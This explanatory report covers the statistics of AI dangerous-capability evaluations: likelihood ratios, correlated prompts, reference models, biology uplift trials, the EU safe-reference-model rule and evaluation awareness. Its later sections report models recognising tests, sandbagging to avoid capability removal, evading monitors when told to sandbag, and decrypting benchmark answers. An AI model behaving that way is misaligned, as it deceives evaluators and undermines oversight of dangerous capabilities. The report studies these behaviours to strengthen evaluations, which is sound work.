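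In practice, the propositions usually don't specify exact rates. If the riskier proposition covers rates of both 0.1% and 1%, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each rate, then average the probability of the result over the two. With equal weights and a safer rate of 0.05%, a clean run of 520 has a ratio of 0.39, instead of the 0.77 it would have if the riskier rate were 0.1% alone. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different weights and get a different ratio from the same test.

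Dangerous-capability evaluators often ask instead whether the model can produce a particular output at all. One confirmed example is then very strong evidence. Kaur gives its ratio as 1 divided by the probability of a false positive, so if checkers wrongly confirm such a finding 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. This assumes the test would certainly have succeeded against a capable model. If it would have succeeded only half the time, the ratio is 50.

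A clean run is almost no evidence on this question only if the test would probably have missed the capability. Kaur also writes that this is true of a clean run of any length, but a long enough run can be strong evidence. If a capable model produced the output on 1 prompt in 1,000, 4,600 clean independent prompts would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.01.

### Related prompts are not independent trials

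All these calculations assume independent trials, but test prompts are often related. A test writer may reword one request ten times, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the rest.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of related ones and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 520 prompts consist of 20 groups of 26, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.5, so the test provides about as much evidence as 149 independent prompts. When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, this changes the likelihood ratio for a run with no harmful responses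 from 0.07 to about 0.47.

Kaur warns that this correction is only rough, because the design effect describes how widely counts vary, not the probability of seeing exactly zero. That probability can be calculated directly with a beta-binomial model, in which each group's harm rate varies around the average. For the same 20 groups and the same correlation, the model gives a ratio of about 0.28, so the clean run is much weaker evidence than it would be with a ratio of 0.07, but stronger than under the rough correction.

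Evaluators can check their tests for repetition. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 200 chemical and biological queries and found that they amounted to 162 distinct ones. All the near-duplicates came from ProtocolQA, the laboratory dataset that OpenAI also adapted. Treating the 200 queries as independent would make confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.11. That error is modest, but comparing wording cannot detect differently phrased questions that depend on the same piece of knowledge.

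Asking the same question repeatedly adds even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven AI models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of repeats would carry only as much information as two independent judgements.

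They then estimated the models' error rates with a method that assumed independence. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. Intervals from a beta-binomial model covered the human value about 90% of the time on the balanced set. Harmful outputs may be less correlated than these judgements, since a model that usually refuses may occasionally comply by chance, but an evaluator would have to measure the correlation before counting repeats as independent trials.

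Developers don't always make clear what they have counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which recorded harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts led to harmful responses, but they can't estimate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

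The mistake would be much larger in a campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different person, or at least a fresh random start, and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

Even separate campaigns may all miss the same weakness. If five independent campaigns all fail, and each had a 90% chance of success against a capable model and a 10% chance against a model without the capability, the combined ratio is about 1 in 59,000. Suppose, however, that 5% of capable models have a weakness that this team's methods would never find. At least 5% of capable models would then survive all five campaigns, compared with 59% of models without the capability, so the ratio could not fall below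 about 0.08. A sixth campaign by the same team would hardly help, but one by a team with different methods might.

### What developers would have to report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 items for developers to complete for each model and each type of harm before they cite a clean run as evidence of safety. Those that matter most for the ratio are:

- the unit the developer counts as a trial, whether a prompt, a campaign or a full repetition;
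- the exact number of trials and of harmful outputs, in the same unit;
- the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related results and the effective sample size;
- q1, measured on a positive control, and q0, or at least an upper limit on it;
- the resulting likelihood ratio, as a number.

The other items include an upper limit on the harm rate, the smallest difference the test could detect, and results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks. The developer must also state the strongest claim the test supports. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible prompt list to reveal, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it is relying on. One item, the amount of evidence required, depends on the test, the prior odds, and how harmful mistakes would be.

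The template fills the main gap in STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, by including q1 and q0. But Kaur is too optimistic in writing that developers already have all the data they need. According to the paper's own limitations section, q1 depends on a positive control that may be a poor stand-in for the tested model, and q0 is even harder to estimate. An upper limit on q0 is a sensible fallback because it understates the evidence from a failed campaign. If q1 is 90% and q0 is at most 30%, the ratio for a failed campaign is at most about 0.14.

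Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none of the documents reported the correlation between related results. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review does not show what developers disclose now. It also concerned rates of harmful output, and some recent capability reports do give exact counts, including Meta's report on its coding model. To calculate a likelihood ratio from that report, a reader would also need to know which of the comparison models, if any, had the dangerous capability.

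## Which AI models could supply the reference data?

A likelihood ratio requires reference models, some known to have a dangerous capability and others known to lack it, and these are hard to find. Forensic scientists can create known cases by recording the same person twice or firing two bullets from one gun, but nobody can do the equivalent for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators cannot observe whether an amateur could build such a weapon with AI. They instead test something related, such as whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

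Wrong labels make a test look less informative than it is. In the first worked example, 80% of capable models and 10% of the others tested positive, a likelihood ratio of 8. If the evaluator had mislabelled one model in five in each group, 66% of the models labelled capable and 24% of those labelled not capable would test positive, and the ratio would appear to be only 2.75. The labels must also come from something other than the test. If an evaluator labels models by their test scores, the test will appear to work perfectly, whatever it measures.

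Cyberattack capabilities are easier to establish than biological ones. Claude Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network, so it certainly has that skill and could serve as a positive control for other tests of it. In biology, the evidence has to come from uplift studies, comparisons with human experts, real incidents, or models that researchers have deliberately built with or without a skill.

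### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one in a real biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but all the materials were harmless.

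The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Participants received only a goal for each task, such as keeping a batch of cells alive through three rounds of growth. They had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

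The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

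Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. That comparison excludes the people who dropped out, which can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and that the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. People with AI tended to get further through each task before they stopped. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

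### What the trial establishes about the models

The trial is weaker evidence of harmlessness than its headline suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Those figures give a likelihood ratio. If AI made no difference, the trial would find no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds, it would find none 64% of the time. Finding no significant benefit therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 for a doubling against no effect, which would lower a 50% probability of a doubling to 40%.

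The counts are stronger evidence than the verdict of "not significant". Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Given nine completions in total, that split is 0.42 times as probable if AI doubled the odds of completion as if it had no effect, and 0.16 times as probable if AI tripled them. The first ratio would lower a 50% probability of a doubling to 30%.

Whether the models count as lacking the capability depends on how much help the evaluator considers dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the threshold is fivefold, the trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models fell short, since the upper end of the credible interval is 2.62.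 If the threshold is a 50% improvement, the trial doesn't show whether the models reached it.

The label would also apply to a collection of models, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models and two new models became available partway through. This matters little for a negative label, because if the whole collection gave novices little help, each model alone probably would have too. But if the trial had found a large effect, it could not have shown which model caused it.

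A label also has to specify the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Their claim is compatible with a small average effect on paid volunteers, some of whom barely used the AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

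Later work suggests why AI helped so little with one of the tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND went through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people with AI ordered materials, and according to the original records, 56 of them ordered the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 went on to make the right product, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

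However, many of the 56 had ordered wrong pieces as well as right ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the other 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, and the models had often given bad advice about it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

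The trial is therefore a poor guide to the risk from current models, but it could still supply reference data. If the developers still offer the mid-2025 models, an evaluator could run a new biology test on them and see whether the test wrongly flags them.

### Do experts make good reference cases?

Many evaluators compare a model's score with that of human experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, treats precisely specified human baselines as critical for judging what new models add to what people can already do. Experts can also serve as a kind of positive control. If people who can certainly do the work fail a test, the test is too hard or measures something else.

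A control of this kind guards against meaningless results. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for software that runs coding agents, tests whether the software blocks access to a file outside its permitted folder. Access might also fail because the file was unreadable, so the benchmark includes a positive control that opens the same file by another route. If the control fails, the software gets no credit for passing the test. Similarly, an evaluator should be little reassured by a model's low score on a dangerous-capability test until a capable person or system has scored well on the same test.

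Experts have scored badly on some of these tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, experts average about 22%, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score around 52%. But a virologist who gets 22% can still work in a laboratory and teach a beginner to do so, and a model that gets 52% may be unable to do either. Written answers and practical competence go together in people because both come from years of training, but they need not go together in a model.

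The laboratory trial suggests that AI models lacked the capability in mid-2025. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers notes that OpenAI's o3, which was available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If the mid-2025 models did lack the capability, then a model can beat experts on a written test without having it, and a test that uses the expert average as its pass mark has at least one false positive.

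The gap is just as clear when people use the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to or above expert level. It calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4, and the confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Even the lower end of that interval is about as high as the upper end of the interval from the laboratory trial.

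### Real incidents, and models built to lack a skill

Even an actual attack might not settle whether a model can help with one. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks incidents and near-misses as the strongest evidence, followed by uplift studies, tests and theoretical arguments. But SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would struggle to prove that the AI made the difference. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and the Aum Shinrikyo sect took years even without that question. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence about any particular model, because few people attempt such attacks.

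Researchers could instead build the reference models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance on one type of question that tests a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

This method has a big advantage over using old or weak models, because a filtered model and an otherwise identical one trained on the full data differ mainly in the missing knowledge. A test that separates them therefore measures that knowledge rather than general ability. An evaluator could do the same with a harmless skill by training one model in an obscure laboratory technique and leaving it out of another's training. If the test couldn't separate those two models, it would probably also fail with a dangerous technique.

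But a model's training data doesn't establish what the model can do. The unfiltered twin has the stand-in knowledge but may still be unable to guide a novice through months of work, and a filtered model might find what it lacks with a search tool. Filtering may also produce a wider gap than evaluators normally face, with one model that knows nothing about a subject and another that knows a lot, whereas the difficult cases are models just below a threshold. Building a model that can help make a weapon, to use as a positive control, would create the hazard that the test is supposed to detect.

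### Can cheaper tests predict uplift?

As a compromise, SecureBio proposes using a few good uplift studies to find out which cheap tests predict their results. It calls such tests "correlates of uplift", by analogy with vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured features of people's immune response to estimate how well a vaccine will protect them.

Researchers would record how participants used the AI during a trial and identify where it helped or misled them. They would then find or write test questions on the same points. If one model led people into a common mistake and another did not, the two models should score differently on those questions. The difference in scores should also match the difference in how much the models helped. Once a test passed these checks, evaluators could run it on each new model without repeating the trial. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues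 is a first step, because evaluators can easily ask a new model to choose pieces of DNA.

The argument depends partly on cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large enough uplift study costs millions, while running an existing test on a new model costs a fraction of either. METR's figures suggest a smaller gap. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR also argues that models now outgrow most tests within months, which limits the savings from reusing them, and that adding another model to a trial is straightforward.

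SecureBio is still right about the cost per model. A trial that compared several models separately would need enough people for each one. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a doubling of the odds at the laboratory trial's completion rates would take more than 400 people per group instead of 77.

The larger difficulty is the number of trials needed to show that a test predicts anything. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test beside what is known about their uplift:

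| Virology test score | Uplift finding |
|---|---|
| About 30% (a 2024 model) | Not significant |
| About 35% (Claude Opus 4) | 1.82 times the score without AI |
| About 38% (a later 2025 model) | 1.97 times the score without AI |
| About 52% (a 2026 model) | "Modest" |

Nobody could fit a reliable relationship to these four rows, although they seem to show a pattern. The findings come from different studies, which graded different kinds of written plan, and the last finding is given only as an adjective, not a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes uplift over the whole process of making a weapon as low, uncertain and not steadily rising.

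METR's post proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the tests that developers use in between. That would be a great improvement. But if each trial produced a label for one model, labelling ten models would take five years. The proposal also assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after a release, which they can't do for models that people have already downloaded.

### The European "safe reference model"

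European regulation already uses a kind of reference model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code offers them a way to show that they comply. The code's official page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Appendix 2 allows a developer to treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if:

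- it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed a full risk assessment that found the risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
- the developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which the code assumes for all its own models;
- nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard a small increase in capability that adds no material risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not need independent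 external evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive assessments for a model that is weaker than one already in use. But it cannot produce a likelihood ratio, because it compares the new model's scores only with those of a single accepted model and requires no data on models that have the capability. Suppose that models without the capability average 40 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reference model and the new model both score 40. If capable models average 60 with the same spread, the new model's score has a likelihood ratio of about 0.14, which is useful evidence of safety. If they average 45, the ratio is about 0.88, and the score provides almost no evidence. The developer would reach the same conclusion under the code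 in both cases.

A safe reference model may still have the dangerous capability. The code's criterion is acceptable risk, and strong safeguards can make the risk acceptable for a model that could otherwise help build a weapon. An evaluator who used such a model as an example of one without the capability would make the labelling mistake described earlier.

Comparing a model with only one other model may reveal little, as a trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows. Novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, which is some evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3. The report mentions a small sample and a significant outlier, and concludes only that neither model gives novices material help. But a small sample is weak support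 for that conclusion, and nobody can use the trial to label Beam without knowing how dangerous Kimi K3 is.

### How many models would be enough?

Suppose an evaluator manages to find ten models that lack the capability, and none of them tests positive. The false-positive rate could still be fairly high. If it were 26%, all ten models would test negative about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 26%.

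The numerator of the ratio cannot exceed 1, so a positive result supports a cautious ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 4. That would raise a 10% probability of danger to 30%. If the test detected only 80% of capable models, the cautious ratio would be about 3.

| Models known to lack the capability | Upper bound on false-positive rate if none tests positive | Highest cautious ratio | Highest cautious ratio if one tests positive |
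|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 21 |

These figures are cautious in the way a criminal court would want, because they avoid overstating the case against the defendant. For AI, missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake, as SecureBio emphasises, and a ratio of 4 may understate a danger. If ten other models known to be capable all tested positive, the small-sample correction used earlier would give a higher, central estimate of 11. An evaluator with so few models should report both ratios.

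A negative result is dangerous if the test has missed a capable model, so the evaluator most needs reference data from models known to be capable. Without these positive controls, the evaluator has no measurement of how often the test misses such models. If the test detects all of three capable models, its miss rate could still be as high as 63%. At that rate, a negative result would lower a 10% probability of danger only to 6.6%, even if harmless models always tested negative. If the test detected all of ten capable models, the probability would fall to 2.8%, and with all of 30 it would fall to just over 1%. Even with 30, the developer would still need safeguards in the earlier example, where a dangerous release did 100 times as much damage as the safeguards cost.

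No one has close to thirty models whose capabilities are well established for biological weapons. That number is more realistic for narrower skills that a computer can check, such as exploiting a particular type of software flaw, because evaluators can label a model by watching it succeed. Each label would cost much less than a laboratory trial, but evaluators would still have to argue that the narrow skill is evidence of the dangerous capability.

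### Why models from one family count for less

The table assumes that the reference models are independent, but many AI models are closely related. A developer may release small, medium and large versions of one model and then update each several times. These versions share much of their training data and many design choices, so leaked test questions that raise one version's score will probably raise the others' too. Models from different companies can also be related, because developers build on the same downloadable models and train on one another's outputs.

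The design effect, used earlier for related prompts, gives a rough correction. Suppose 30 models come from six families of five, and the correlation between test results within a family is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 30 models count as about ten independent ones, and the highest cautious ratio falls from about 10 to about 4. If models in the same family always got the same result, the 30 models would count as only six, and the ratio would be about 2.5. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real one, which is difficult with so few families.

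The European code does not discourage this dependence. It treats developers as knowing enough about their own models, so a developer's easiest choice of reference is its own previous release. If the company's methods consistently failed to bring out some ability, the new model and the previous one would look equally safe.

Evaluators can check for the problem by leaving out one model family at a time. They would set the pass mark and estimate the ratios using the other families, then test both on the one left out, much as voice researchers do with speakers. Good results on a family the evaluator had never used would be more reassuring than good results on an unseen version of a familiar model.

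### Which models belong in the comparison?

Forensic scientists choose reference speakers from the relevant population, such as men with the caller's accent. An AI test will look much better than it is if the group that lacks the capability is filled with old, weak models, which are tempting to use because nobody would dispute their labels.

Suppose 90% of capable models test positive, along with 2% of weak older models and 50% of recent models that fall just short of the capability. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 45 if the comparison group is the older models and 1.8 if it is the recent ones. If the evaluator pools 90 older models with 10 recent ones, the false-positive rate is 6.8% and the ratio is about 13. Adding more old models would raise the ratio further and narrow its confidence interval, without making the test any better at judging a new model.

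For a leading developer's new release, the relevant models are recent ones of similar general ability, some just above the threshold and some just below it. Models just above the threshold are needed because a test that always detects a hugely capable model may miss one that is barely capable. The evaluator should test all of them with the same tools, computing budget and level of safeguards as the new model, and label each as above or below the threshold for the same kind of user. A specialised model trained on biological data might belong in the comparison for a test of virus design but not for a test of coaching novices.

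These requirements conflict. The models most like a new release are usually others from the same family, which are the least independent, and people dispute the labels of models near the threshold. The conflict worsens as models age. The mid-2025 models from the laboratory trial have some of the best-supported labels in biology, but they are already well behind the models that developers were testing in late 2026. When a new model outperforms every earlier one, no reference models have similar ability, so evaluators have to extrapolate any ratio from weaker models.

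## What if the tested model behaves differently from the reference models?

A likelihood ratio measured on reference models is correct for a new model only if the new model responds to the test as they did. It may respond differently if it is stronger than all of them, if the evaluator put a different amount of effort into eliciting its capabilities, or if it recognises the test and hides what it can do. Hiding is the hardest of these problems to fix, because it limits how reassuring it can be to find no dangerous capability, however many trials the evaluator runs.

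### A model stronger than every reference

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit from these tasks alone. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

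For such models, the calculated ratio depends mostly on the assumed shape of the score distributions. In the earlier example, models with the capability averaged 60 points and models without it averaged 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how the ratio changes if the scores of models without the capability are more spread out.

| New model's score | Ratio if the standard deviation is 10 | Ratio if it is 12 | Ratio if it is 15 |
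|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 400 | 42 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 110 | 1.5 |

With only ten reference models in that group, an evaluator could not tell these three spreads apart. The choice among them matters little at 60 points, where reference scores are plentiful, but at 100 it changes the ratio by a factor of more than 10,000. The evaluator would do better to cap the reported ratio at the highest value the reference scores can support, as forensic laboratories do.

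A low score can also mislead. Developers often test for simpler skills they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and treat failure as reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that the simpler skill and the dangerous one might appear together or in an unexpected order. Failing Anthropic's "necessary but insufficient" tests for CB-2 is strong evidence that a model lacks that capability only if new models acquire skills in roughly the order Anthropic expects.

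### Different elicitation effort

Better tools can change a score as much as a new generation of models would. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common kind of programming error in 5% of cases. With better supporting software, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. An evaluator who saw only the 5% and the 71% would have mistaken the effect of the software for a huge advance in the model.

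GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may need less help of this kind. But *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between models. It tested how well they can tell test transcripts from real use when asked directly. An earlier study had chosen its questions to suit one OpenAI model and used them on every other model. Choosing the questions separately for each model raised scores by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Identical prompts therefore do not guarantee equal elicitation.

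Testing the new model with more or less effort than the reference models can distort the ratio in either direction. In the running example, 80% of capable models and 10% of the others test positive, so a negative result has a ratio of 0.22. Suppose those figures came from thorough elicitation, but the evaluator tested the new model in a hurry, and only 40% of capable models and 5% of the others would test positive under hurried testing. A negative result then has a ratio of 0.63, and lowers a 10% probability of danger to 6.6%, not to the 2.4% the evaluator would calculate from the original figures.

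Suppose the evaluator tested the reference models years ago with basic tools and the new model with the best available. If the better tools would have raised the reference models' pass rates to 95% and 40%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, not 8. The evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the reference models with the new tools, but only while somebody still has access to those models.

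Readers often cannot check any of this. The European code requires signatories to use elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, compared eight developers' reports with that requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, though OpenAI did not specify which tests used which. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done such elicitation without reporting it, but nobody outside the companies could match their results to reference data.

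### How often do models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but a model working on a task may never assess whether it is being tested.

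Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, did this for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In six artificial environments, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Evaluators use that setting to bring out a model's full ability, but it may also make the model more likely to notice the test.

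How often a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own environments, but cautions that models may be aware without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that caution with its finding that, in all six models it covers, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

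Anthropic looks inside its models in a similar way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) collects the company's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

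### Recognising a test is not the same as hiding from it

It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose improved the results substantially, and an incorrect one made them substantially worse.

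Those tests measured safe behaviour, and evidence about models hiding abilities is thinner. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that, in a suitable scenario, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed. However, Anthropic thought in May 2026 that test awareness had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour, and in July it found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model has less reason to hide an ability at work than in a test for dangerous capabilities, and monitors may miss sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without specialised monitors detecting it.

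### The limit that sandbagging sets

Let s be the probability that a model with the dangerous capability would hide it throughout the test. If the model hides it, the result is certain to be clean. If it doesn't, each independent trial still has some probability q1 of revealing the capability, so all n trials miss it with probability (1 − q1)ⁿ. Together,

P(clean result, if the model has the capability) = s + (1 − s)(1 − q1)ⁿ

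More trials shrink the second term towards zero but do not change s. The probability of a clean result from a model without the capability is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is at least s.

| Probability s that a capable model would hide | Largest possible reduction in the odds of danger | Lowest probability of danger after a clean result, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 0.1% |
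| 5% | 20-fold | 0.6% |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 5.3% |

A developer who started at 10% and used the earlier 1% cut-off for adding safeguards could drop them after a clean result only if s were below about 9%, even if the test were otherwise perfect.

Evaluators reach the limit quickly. The five failed expert campaigns in the earlier example had a combined ratio of about 1 in 59,000, but if s is 0.2, the ratio is about 0.34. It would have been lower, 0.26, after only two campaigns. The ratio then rises because each campaign has a 10% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model. The probability of a clean result from such a model falls from 81% after two campaigns to 59% after five, while a model that hides perfectly always gives a clean result.

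This resembles the earlier case of a weakness that one team's methods could never find, but here a second team with different methods would not help if the model recognised both teams' tests. Kaur makes the same point using information theory. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results combined can carry no more information than that policy does. Kaur also warns that a detection rate measured on a positive control is too high for a model that recognises the test if the control did not recognise it.

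Apollo's 41.1% and Anthropic's 43% are shares of samples, some of them from models with no reason to hide anything, so they are not estimates of s. To count towards s, a capable model must recognise the test, choose to underperform, and succeed every time. If a model had an independent 50% chance of recognising each of ten trials, it would recognise all ten in only about one test in 1,000. In the other tests, the trials it failed to recognise could expose it. Recognition is unlikely to be independent, though, because trials in one test tend to share a format.

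If half of capable models recognised a whole test and a tenth of those successfully hid their capability, s would be 5%. Nobody has measured how often models that recognise a test successfully hide dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator should give the likelihood ratio for several values of s.

This limit does not apply to successes. If s is 0.2, the ratio for a positive result in the running example falls only from 8 to 6.4, and further independent successes can raise it without limit. But the evaluator has to check that the success was genuine. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a test of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers. Those successes were poor evidence of search skill, though they revealed other abilities.

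### Validation designs that would expose the problem

Leaving out one model family at a time, as described earlier, would expose a test that works only on its designers' own models. The questions that suited one OpenAI model but worked less well on others are an example. Li and colleagues also found differences between models when they had six models judge real conversations produced by each of the six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least test-like, and the model that produced the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements. Reference data drawn mostly from one company's models could therefore bias results for other companies' models.

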